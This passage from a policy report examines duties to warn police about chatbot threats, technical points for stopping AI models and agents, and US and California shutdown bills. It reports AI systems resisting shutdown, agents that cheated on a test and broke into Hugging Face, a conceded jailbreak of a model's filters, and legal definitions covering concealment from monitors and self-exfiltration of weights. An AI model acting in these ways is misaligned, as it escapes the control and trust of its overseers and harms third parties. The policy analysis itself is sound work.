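| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 100 |
| Detector and human review | 720 | 1,000 | 42% | 280 |
| Higher threshold alone | 500 | 10,000 | 4.8% | 500 |
| Higher threshold and human review | 400 | 100 | 80% | 600 |

All these numbers are invented, and the assumption that reviewers correctly dismiss 99% of innocent users is probably the most optimistic. Reviewers mostly see the same words as the detector, and they cannot ask the user's family what is going on or check whether the user owns a gun. If they correctly dismissed only 90% of the innocent users, the company using the lower threshold would refer 10,000 innocent people, and only about 7% of its referrals would be correct.

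The example also counts each user only once. If each user had 100 conversations a year, and the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of conversations, it would produce 10 million false flags a year. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 900 full-time staff. Many of the flags would concern the same people, such as crime writers, so a company could avoid some of this work by keeping a record of users it had already cleared.

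The best threshold for referring a user to police depends on how much harm a mistaken referral does and how often a correct one prevents violence. Most people who think about an attack never carry one out, and police may have no grounds to act against those who would. OpenAI's old criteria, which required a target, a method and a time, favored keeping mistaken referrals low. OpenAI dropped that requirement, accepting more mistaken referrals in order to miss fewer people who are planning violence.

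### Whether a duty should be mandatory

The main argument for a mandatory duty is that the company may be the only one that knows about the danger. A friend or teacher might notice that a teenager is angry, but only the company can read what the teenager asked its chatbot. Under a voluntary system, the company also decides in private how much danger justifies a warning. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, objects that the public cannot tell whether such a system works. He also thinks that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, and the arithmetic supports him.

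Soon after the shooting, Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) for openness about companies' reporting thresholds instead of compulsory reporting. Bill C-34 largely follows this approach. Publishing the criteria would let outsiders compare companies and criticize thresholds that are too high or too low. It would not stop a company from publishing sensible criteria and then ignoring its own reviewers, which is roughly what the plaintiffs say OpenAI's leaders did.

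Privacy advocates think that even Bill C-34 goes too far. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, argues in The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that a service would have to scrutinize a vast number of lawful conversations to find the ones it must interrupt. Because companies would face penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, he expects them to pass doubtful cases to the police, who would then see private conversations without asking a judge.

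The first part of his argument is weaker than the second. Software can interrupt a conversation to show a crisis line number without anyone reading the conversation, and OpenAI was already scanning for violence before the bill existed. But he is right about the incentive. If a law punished companies for missed threats but never for mistaken referrals, a cautious company would refer nearly everyone its detector flagged. In the example, that would mean reporting 100,000 innocent people to catch 180 more planners than it would with human review.

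A duty to report could also discourage people from seeking help. Someone with violent thoughts who has told nobody else might tell a chatbot, but might stop if they expected a police visit. Research on therapy offers some evidence for this. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that American states' mandatory duty-to-warn laws had raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This one comparison isn't conclusive, since the states may have differed in other ways. A chatbot is also a poor substitute for treatment, and one that keeps discussing an attack with a user may do more harm than one that loses the user's trust. Still, the risk of discouraging people from seeking help is a good reason to refer most troubled users to a crisis service and involve the police only when a user threatens others.

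Police could misuse the reports. Officers might keep files on people who never threatened anyone, and some governments would define protest as a threat to safety. A malicious person could also type threats into someone else's account to send police to the account owner's home. A law could reduce these dangers by naming one trained police unit to receive reports, limiting what it may do with them and requiring it to delete them if it finds no threat. These limits would work only where courts enforce them, so a global company would need to be able to refuse the duty in some countries.

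The most defensible duty to warn would apply only once a trained reviewer had concluded that a user posed a credible and serious danger to someone's life, whether or not the danger was imminent. Executives could not overrule the reviewer without recording their reasons, and the company would not be liable for an honest mistake in deciding whether to warn. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are right about what OpenAI's reviewers recommended, this rule would have required OpenAI to give a warning in June 2025, or at least to explain in writing why it did not.

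A company could escape this duty by employing fewer reviewers, just as a provider can avoid reporting abuse images by not looking for them. Lawmakers could require large services to have some system for detecting and reviewing threats, but that would again raise Neilson's objection to mass scanning and, in the United States, the question of whether the company was searching on the government's behalf. The duty also wouldn't help when a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because there is no operator to read the conversation or call anyone.

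## What can technically be stopped, and by whom

A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop dangerous use in several ways, from closing one account to shutting down the servers. Closing an account disturbs few people but is easy to get around, while shutting down the servers is harder to get around but interrupts a lot of harmless work. Different companies often control different measures, and hardly any of these measures are available for a model that people have already downloaded.

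### From one account to a data center

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared and already knows what it needs to stop.

| Point | Who controls it | How fast | What else it interrupts | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One account | Developer or deployer | Seconds | Little, unless many people share the account | New accounts, other companies' models |
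| One capability | Developer | Minutes to turn off a feature, weeks to build a good filter | Legitimate use of the same capability | New jailbreaks |
| Rate of use | Developer or deployer | Minutes | Heavy legitimate users | A single dangerous answer |
| A whole model | Developer, and any cloud company that hosts it | Hours to days | Every product that relies on the model | Actions already under way, copies elsewhere |
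| Cloud computers | Cloud company | Minutes | Other programs on the same machines | Copies on other companies' machines |
| A data center | Its operator | Minutes | Every customer in the building | Copies in other data centers |

A single account can serve thousands of people. If a bank runs its customer assistant through one account with a developer, closing that account cuts off the assistant for all the bank's customers. Only the bank can block an individual customer who is causing trouble, because the developer may not know who the customers are. Bans also depend on the developer recognizing banned people who come back, which OpenAI failed to do with the Tumbler Ridge killer.

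Blocking a capability affects everyone who uses the model. The developer might turn off web access or add a filter that blocks requests to find software flaws. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's filter within 18 days of withdrawing the model, but the new one also blocks some ordinary coding work.

A rate limit mainly gives the developer more time to respond to an attack. Suppose an attack takes 50,000 requests to a model. At 10,000 requests an hour it would take five hours, and at 100 an hour it would take about three weeks. An attacker with 100 accounts could get back to five hours, unless the developer noticed that the accounts belonged together. A rate limit doesn't help if a single answer is dangerous, such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

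A developer can withdraw a whole model quickly, as Anthropic did on the evening of 12 June. But OpenAI took nine days in July to find and stop every version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack. A developer may not know everywhere its model is running. If it also sells the model through cloud companies that run copies on their own machines, it needs their help to stop those copies.

A cloud company can shut down rented machines without the developer's agreement. But it normally sees how much computing power a customer uses and not what for, so someone else has to tell it which machines to stop.

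Cutting the power to a data center is the bluntest method. The local utility may not be able to shut one down quickly, because batteries and generators keep data centers running when the grid fails. Perez warns that a power cut can also destroy the logs that investigators need. He found no AI law in force that covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply. He and others have proposed letting officials order the companies that control these to act.

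### Agents spread over several services

An agent is harder to halt than a chatbot because several companies may each run part of it. Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to order stock. A developer supplies the model, a cloud company's server runs the agent's program, and the wholesaler has given the program the passwords to its email and bank accounts. One night the agent starts placing enormous orders.

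If the developer stops the model from answering, the program keeps running, and the orders it has already sent still go through. If the cloud company shuts down the server, the program can start again on another one. If the wholesaler blocks the email account, the program may order through suppliers' websites instead. The wholesaler should probably revoke the bank password first, since that prevents payments whatever the model produces. The wholesaler would then have to stop the program and cancel the orders one by one.

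Once a payment is complete, nothing the wholesaler stops will undo it. Perez therefore suggests that the law should require a delay between the instruction and its final effect for risky actions whose potential harm justifies the wait. For example, a bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a storage company could keep deleted files recoverable.

The July attack involved a point of control missing from his list of sites. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Permanently closing the store might have ended their cooperation without halting any individual agent.

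When many companies have to act together, one that refuses can make the effort fail. A worm called Conficker began spreading across the internet in November 2008, and containing it took antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organizations that register domain names, all of which took part voluntarily. A participant quoted by Perez said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

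Giving more people the power to stop an agent also gives an impostor more people to imitate. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator's privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Before an emergency happens, the companies involved need a way to check who is giving the command. Some AI systems have acted against attempts to stop them, so a stop should also rely on controls that the system cannot reach.

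### Hospitals and utilities that depend on a model

Suppose the hospitals under attack decide which emergency patients to treat first using the same model as their attackers. If the developer switches the model off for everyone, it stops the attackers from using it but also disrupts the emergency rooms.

A developer could prepare for this by keeping a list of essential customers and being able to shut out everyone else. In late June, the US government similarly let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again before the controls ended. Such a list would protect the hospitals only if the attackers had not stolen a hospital's account.

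Hospitals can prepare as well. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when an AI system stops, enough to sort patients, authorize payments or supply water. He finds no such duty in existing law. Business continuity rules make some of these institutions plan for emergencies, but do not require them to be able to deliver this minimum service without AI.

Backups are necessary because stopping a system does not repair the damage it has done. In one scenario, an agent takes electricity away from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After someone halts the agent, the plants still need days to return to full capacity.

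### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, and what is missing when nobody does. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported AI harms maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. He used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then applied the rules separately to the other 1,400.

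The models used the database's summary of each incident and up to eight reports on it to classify whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved differences between their classifications by a set procedure and decided many of the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

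Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or 80%. Of the other 241, companies withdrew the system themselves in 76, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and a platform or cloud company cut the system off in 34. An automatic technical stop, the nearest thing to a kill switch, worked in the remaining 32.

The 972 incidents include 340 in which someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. The missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of them and technical in 126. The proportions differ greatly by type of harm:

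| Type of incident | Legal or institutional gap | Technical gap | Share legal or institutional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Agents, with any type of harm (also counted above) | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row is weak evidence about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots.

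The models coded no incident as impossible to stop, but that does not mean the technology to stop each one existed. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot killed its driver because its cameras could not tell a white trailer from a bright sky. The study treats a stop in that case as possible but technically missing, although it would have required inventing a better detector.

The 80% figure depends on what counts as a stop. Perez counted Uber's suspension of its driverless-car tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but not a California shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a small child. The database also records mostly things that went wrong in public, so it is unlikely to include a system that a company quietly stopped before it did any harm. The true share of dangerous systems that are stopped is therefore probably higher than 20%.

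The split between legal and technical gaps is even less reliable. Before he settled their disagreements, the two models gave the same answer on feasibility in only about 60% of incidents, and he has no figure for how often they matched on which element was missing. He also rechecked 24 cases on which they had matched, chosen for their difficulty, and changed the answer in five.

The coding rule that matters most required the models to classify deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, even though, according to the same rules, nobody can reliably screen out such content beforehand. A reader who considers that a technical problem would reclassify many cases as technical gaps. The contrast between types of harm is more credible than the exact numbers.

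### California's "full shutdown" duty

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to build the means to stop their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The final text, California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them.

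Before training such a model, a developer would have needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant ending the model's training and the operation of the model and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies and versions modified at relatively low cost. The developer would have had to describe in a safety plan when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez notes that operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances.

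The bill left the decision to shut down with the developer. The attorney general could have sued a company for breaking the law, but no official could have ordered an immediate stop. The AI Kill Switch Act in Congress would combine a similar duty with a power to give orders.

Because the duty began before training, it could have covered the unreleased model behind the July attack. OpenAI already had the means to stop that model, so the requirement to write down the conditions for a shutdown might have helped more. If the company's plan had listed agents reaching the internet without permission as one of those conditions, its staff would have had a clearer reason to stop the tests in June.

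Supporters of open-weight models objected that no developer can guarantee to shut down copies on other people's computers. The final text addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown requirement to models "controlled by a developer". Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that companies had to be able to turn off models "they directly control". The developer of an open-weight model could therefore have complied by being able to stop its own copies, even though other people's copies would have kept running.

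The bill dealt with those other copies earlier, by barring developers from releasing any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Release is a developer's last chance to prevent harm from open weights. Open-weight developers still had a reason to dislike the bill, because they would have had to judge in advance what others might do with modified versions.

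In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it imposed strict standards on harmless uses of large models. He did not criticize the shutdown duty. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. A year after the veto, Newsom signed the more limited SB 53, which requires developers to report dangerous incidents but does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

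By September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom was reconsidering a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced AI models. On the 18th he ordered state agencies to report by 16 November on whether one was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order did not require a kill switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that it asked experts to consider one alongside independent audits.

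The resulting report went further than SB 1047 by recommending that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown. It also proposed that developers work out stopping procedures with their cloud providers and have independent specialists test the procedures regularly, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The procedures would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. Regular testing is an improvement, because a company that has never tried to stop its model cannot be sure it can. But the report acknowledged that models already running on outside servers would be difficult to disable, a gap SB 1047 also had.

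### Copies outside the developer's control

*Deployment Corrections*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's framework for responding to incidents, excludes open models because restrictions on their use are "largely unenforceable".

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why these copies are so hard to contain. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, which fill large, conspicuous buildings, but running the finished model may take only a few chips. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive.

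Stolen weights may be slightly easier to contain than published ones. If only a few people have them, the police might reach those people before the weights spread. But the police could not easily show that nobody had made another copy.

A government would struggle to verify that even the developer's own copies are gone. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and the developer saves many intermediate versions. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem and points out that a developer might secretly keep a copy. When the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum delete its face-recognition models in 2021, it relied on the company's sworn statement, as Perez notes. A rival country worried about a dangerous military model would not be satisfied with such a statement, though it may be enough for a photo app.

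### Measures that exist and measures still on paper

Since finished models are hard to contain, some researchers want governments to be able to stop dangerous ones from being built. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) listed 35 measures that governments might use to halt or restrict AI, and graded how ready the technology for each was. All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to developing the most advanced AI.

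| Readiness in 2025 | Number of measures | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High: no technological obstacle | 15 | Tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centers, restricting the release of weights |
| Medium: needs significant work | 12 | Protecting weights from theft, gathering AI chips in registered data centers |
| Low: no working prototype | 8 | Chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use, models that run only on particular hardware |

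A high grade does not mean anyone has adopted the measure. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center without any new technology, but they would first need the right to enter. The grades are preliminary estimates from July 2025, and some of the technology may have advanced since then.

Most of the 35 measures would take months or years to set up, so they would not help in an attack that lasts a few hours. Chips with built-in controls are a partial exception. In one proposal that Perez discusses, a chip would work only while its manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing its authorization. Officials could stop a model by letting the authorization lapse, even if the model's operator refused to cooperate. They would still need to know which chips the model was running on and to trust whoever controlled the renewals.

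Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He lists fifteen developments that would weaken this ability, and considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. For example, a government that refuses international inspections can later accept them, but it cannot take back a dangerous model once its weights are public.

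His list of almost irreversible changes also includes better training methods. By the estimates he cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. At the fastest, it would need about three in two years, and inspectors would have little chance of finding them.

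Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking AI chips now, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and develop ways to check what the chips are doing. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. He expects these steps to cost relatively little, but universities and small companies might disagree, since they would depend even more on a handful of suppliers.

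He admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is. That uncertainty is a reason to act early, but it also makes it hard for a government to show that any restriction is necessary yet. His proposal to track chips seems the easiest to defend, because it leaves people free to use them and gives officials information they could not reconstruct in an emergency.

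## Proposed orders to AI developers in the United States

No American law written for AI lets an official order a developer to stop a dangerous model, even if the developer has the means to stop it but refuses. Members of Congress and California's governor proposed several such powers in the second half of 2026, but none had become law by 5 December. The proposals differ most in when officials could act, with some allowing them to respond to a danger and the best-known bill making them wait until something had gone wrong.

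### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Operating a product that incorporates such a system also counts, so the bill would cover some deployers. For example, a software company that earned $600 million from an assistant built on another company's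 model would have to be able to shut down the assistant, though it could not stop the underlying model.

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, which is a poor fit for an industry that replaces its models every few months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so that model earned nothing in 2025. Officials would presumably count income from the company's earlier models. But the text refers to revenue from "such technology", and a developer challenging an order could argue that this means only the model in question.

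A developer that only publishes weights for download may fall outside the bill, because a download is not clearly a hosted service or anything similar. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account how developers release their weights. These updates might bring open-weight developers under the bill, but the developers still could not stop other people's copies.

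### The duty to keep a means of stopping

Within 90 days, the Secretary would also have to issue rules requiring each company to maintain the ability to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

Slowing a model down is not on that list. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as requiring developers to be able to throttle their systems, but the bill's text only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring this. The Secretary must also consider requiring companies to be able to disable a single capability, or to move services that depend on a model to a backup or an earlier version. Those options would matter a great deal to a hospital that depends on the same model its attackers are using.

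The text does not require companies to test any of these abilities. It also does not count a failure caused by a "technical defect" as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown and the company's off switch failed because of a software fault, the company could spend four weeks repairing it and still argue that it had not broken the law.

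### What counts as a covered incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- A system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
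- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions and getting hold of its own weights, all without authorization.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

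The definition covers a broad range of misbehavior by AI systems. An agent that changed one of its own permission settings to finish a coding task could fall into the last category even if it harmed nobody. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a shutdown would be hard to justify, but the Secretary could still give some order.

The definition covers much less when people misuse a model. If American attackers use a model to break into American hospitals' computers, the model is doing what its users want. Until ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million, the Secretary would have to argue that the attack was a goal the "developer or operator" did not intend. The developer did not intend it, but the bill does not define "operator", and attackers who run their own agent might qualify as one.

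Under the bill, the Secretary may require companies to have graduated responses ready for a "credible risk" of an incident, but may not order anyone to use them until an incident actually occurs.

### Whether it would have applied in June and July

Lieu's office claimed that the bill addresses the problems behind both the attack on Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models, but its text does not clearly support either claim.

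In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents pursued a goal nobody had given them, cheating on their test, and broke into another company to do it. This resembles a typical loss of control, but the test was of hacking ability, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such an incident at all.

The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any environment OpenAI controlled. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A court might well decide that an attack on another company's computers cannot be part of a test, but the wording leaves room to argue otherwise.

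A bigger obstacle is that the bill covers companies based on the technology they offer to others, and the attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was already available to customers. Read literally, the bill might have let the Secretary stop only GPT-5.6 Sol. An order would probably have changed little, since OpenAI began shutting the models down on the day it discovered its role.

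The Fable 5 jailbreak is easier to judge because no covered incident had occurred. Amazon's researchers showed that they could get past the model's filters, but nobody had died or reported large losses, and the model had hidden nothing. It found software flaws because the researchers asked it to. The Secretary would have had no power to act until an attacker used the technique and caused a disaster.

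The bill would not have protected Anthropic from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter either, because the bill does not stop other departments from using export controls.

Congress could fix much of this by covering models that companies use only internally, limiting the exclusion to tests that affect nobody outside the company, and letting the Secretary act on an imminent danger. The last change would also make mistaken orders more likely.

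### The order and the appeal

Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require any of the four kinds of stop or another proportionate measure. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell operators and users, as far as it can, how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. Officials would check compliance through audits, inspections or remote data. This would fill a gap that Perez found in the EU AI Act, under which nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped.

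The appeal is quick at first and then slow. Suppose that the bill had applied to Fable 5 and that Anthropic had received a Homeland Security order when it received Lutnick's letter:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | | Friday 12 June, 5:21 pm |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | Sunday 14 June, 5:21 pm |
| Secretary decides | Five days after the request | Friday 19 June |
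| Company petitions the D.C. Circuit | 60 days after the order | Tuesday 11 August |

Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order. If the Secretary has not answered after five days, the request fails. A company could therefore stay shut down without being told why its arguments were rejected.

The American AI Security Act, a rival bill, has the opposite default. It would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, normally within 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Each default makes some sense in its setting, since a delay before release mostly costs the developer money, whereas lifting an emergency order because an official was slow might restart an attack.

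The company has 60 days to go to court and does not have to wait for them to pass, and the text does not clearly require it to ask the Secretary first. Anthropic could have gone to the D.C. Circuit on the Monday. That court can suspend an agency's order while it considers a case, but the bill sets no deadline for its ruling. In reality, Lutnick withdrew his controls after 18 days, and an appeals court might easily take longer to rule.

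### Fines that bite small companies hardest

A company would owe up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Before imposing either fine, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing, and consider factors such as past violations and good faith.

A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. The higher fine is nearly 15 times that amount and would use up a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the same fine would take about 15% of its daily revenue.

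A company whose model brings in more than $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, would lose more in sales by obeying an order to switch it off than it would pay in fines for refusing. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, and executives who ignored a judge would risk contempt. The threat of contempt, more than the fine, would have to make the largest developers comply.

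### California's proposal

The November report from California's Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, gives developers the first responsibility for containing a system that has gone wrong. According to CalMatters, state officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to do so. Developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they can shut their models down, which the federal bill does not require. Random Length News calls this part of the plan "verified risk-containment protocols". A complete shutdown would be the last resort, after narrower steps. The state's order would take effect at once, so any review would have to come afterwards.

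This trigger suits the hospital case, in which the developer knows about the attack and will not restrict its model. It might also have suited the Fable 5 dispute if David Sacks, the former White House official, was right that Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model. California would first have had to decide that the jailbreak was dangerous enough. The trigger would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI stopped its agents once it understood what they had done, and before that nobody outside the company knew whom to ask.

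Legislators will have to decide what counts as a refusal. A developer may agree to contain its system and then do it slowly or badly. Although OpenAI was cooperating, it took nine days to find and stop every version of the model behind the July attack. A short deadline for effective containment would be easier to apply than a test of whether the company is willing to comply.

They will also have to decide how bad the danger must be. The report covers only catastrophic risk, and an attack on a few hospitals might not meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

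It is also hard to decide where a single state's order should apply. If California's order applied only within the state, attackers elsewhere could keep using the model, but shutting the model off everywhere would impose California's decision on people in other states and countries who had no say in it. The state can argue that it is regulating companies on its own territory, but a developer would probably challenge such a broad order.

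The proposal is still a recommendation, though Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's ideas on independent evaluation, but his published remarks did not endorse the shutdown power.

### The ballot measure

Californians had earlier proposed a stronger regulator by ballot initiative. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the California Legislative Analyst's Office's fiscal review from January, describes a seven-member California AI Safety Commission that could have issued emergency orders to address "imminent catastrophic harm". The commission would also have certified companies every year and, in limited circumstances, could have made them delay expanding their systems' capabilities.

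The measure's penalties were far heavier than those in the federal bill. For some violations, a company could have owed up to 20% of its California revenue. A company that earned a tenth of its $50 billion revenue in the state could have owed $1 billion, equal to the federal bill's maximum daily penalty for 50 days. Certain executives would have faced personal penalties of up to $1 million per knowing violation, and the most serious deliberate conduct would have carried two to six years in prison. The review estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies.

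The measure evidently did not become law, since in November the governor's experts were still recommending a new state power to order emergency shutdowns.

### FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR

Three other proposals in Congress would give the power to the Commerce Department and let it act before an incident occurs. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" and would set civil or criminal penalties for companies that disobey.

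The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the same scale as in California's law. Despite the word "imminent", the disaster itself doesn't have to be close. A Secretary could argue that a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon in three years already poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

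The July text also covers risks from developing, storing and using a model, so it can apply to a model that is not on sale. The Commerce Department could have considered the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack, but it would have had to show that such a model could cause harm on a vastly larger scale than the attack did.

The text excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". This exception would matter for a jailbreak like the one in June. Anthropic's main defense, that competing models could produce the same results, would not satisfy it, although the fact that the flaws were already known might.

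Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority would cover the hospital attack even before anyone died.

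*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) considers it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. But most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, while the emergency power would begin almost at once. In the meantime, the Secretary could stop a model without the evaluators who are supposed to judge when that is necessary. Commerce was in much the same position in June, when it acted on evidence it has never published.

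The MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An official who doubted a model's safety could withhold approval, which is much easier than proving an emergency. Schiff had argued in October that companies face too much pressure from competitors and the need for profit to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Requiring approval before release would not by itself prevent a model from escaping during a company's own tests, which come earlier.

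Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues call her version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It would still let the government block dangerous models.

### Amodei's call and Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a power of this kind two days before the government used export controls on his company. In a 10 June essay, he proposed requiring an independent audit before the public launch of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (2026) lists the four dangers that auditors would look for: hacking ability, help with biological weapons, the automation of research in dangerous fields, and loss of human control. If the auditors found an unacceptable risk, the government could block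 the model's deployment, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the call sounded like a market leader trying to "freeze the market", though he admitted this was difficult to prove. Anthropic's proposals weaken the accusation somewhat, because its June framework would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. New companies would be exempt, at least until they became serious competitors.

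By November, Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill in which the power was much narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only over a near-term, foreseeable risk that more than 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or that damage would exceed $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending one.

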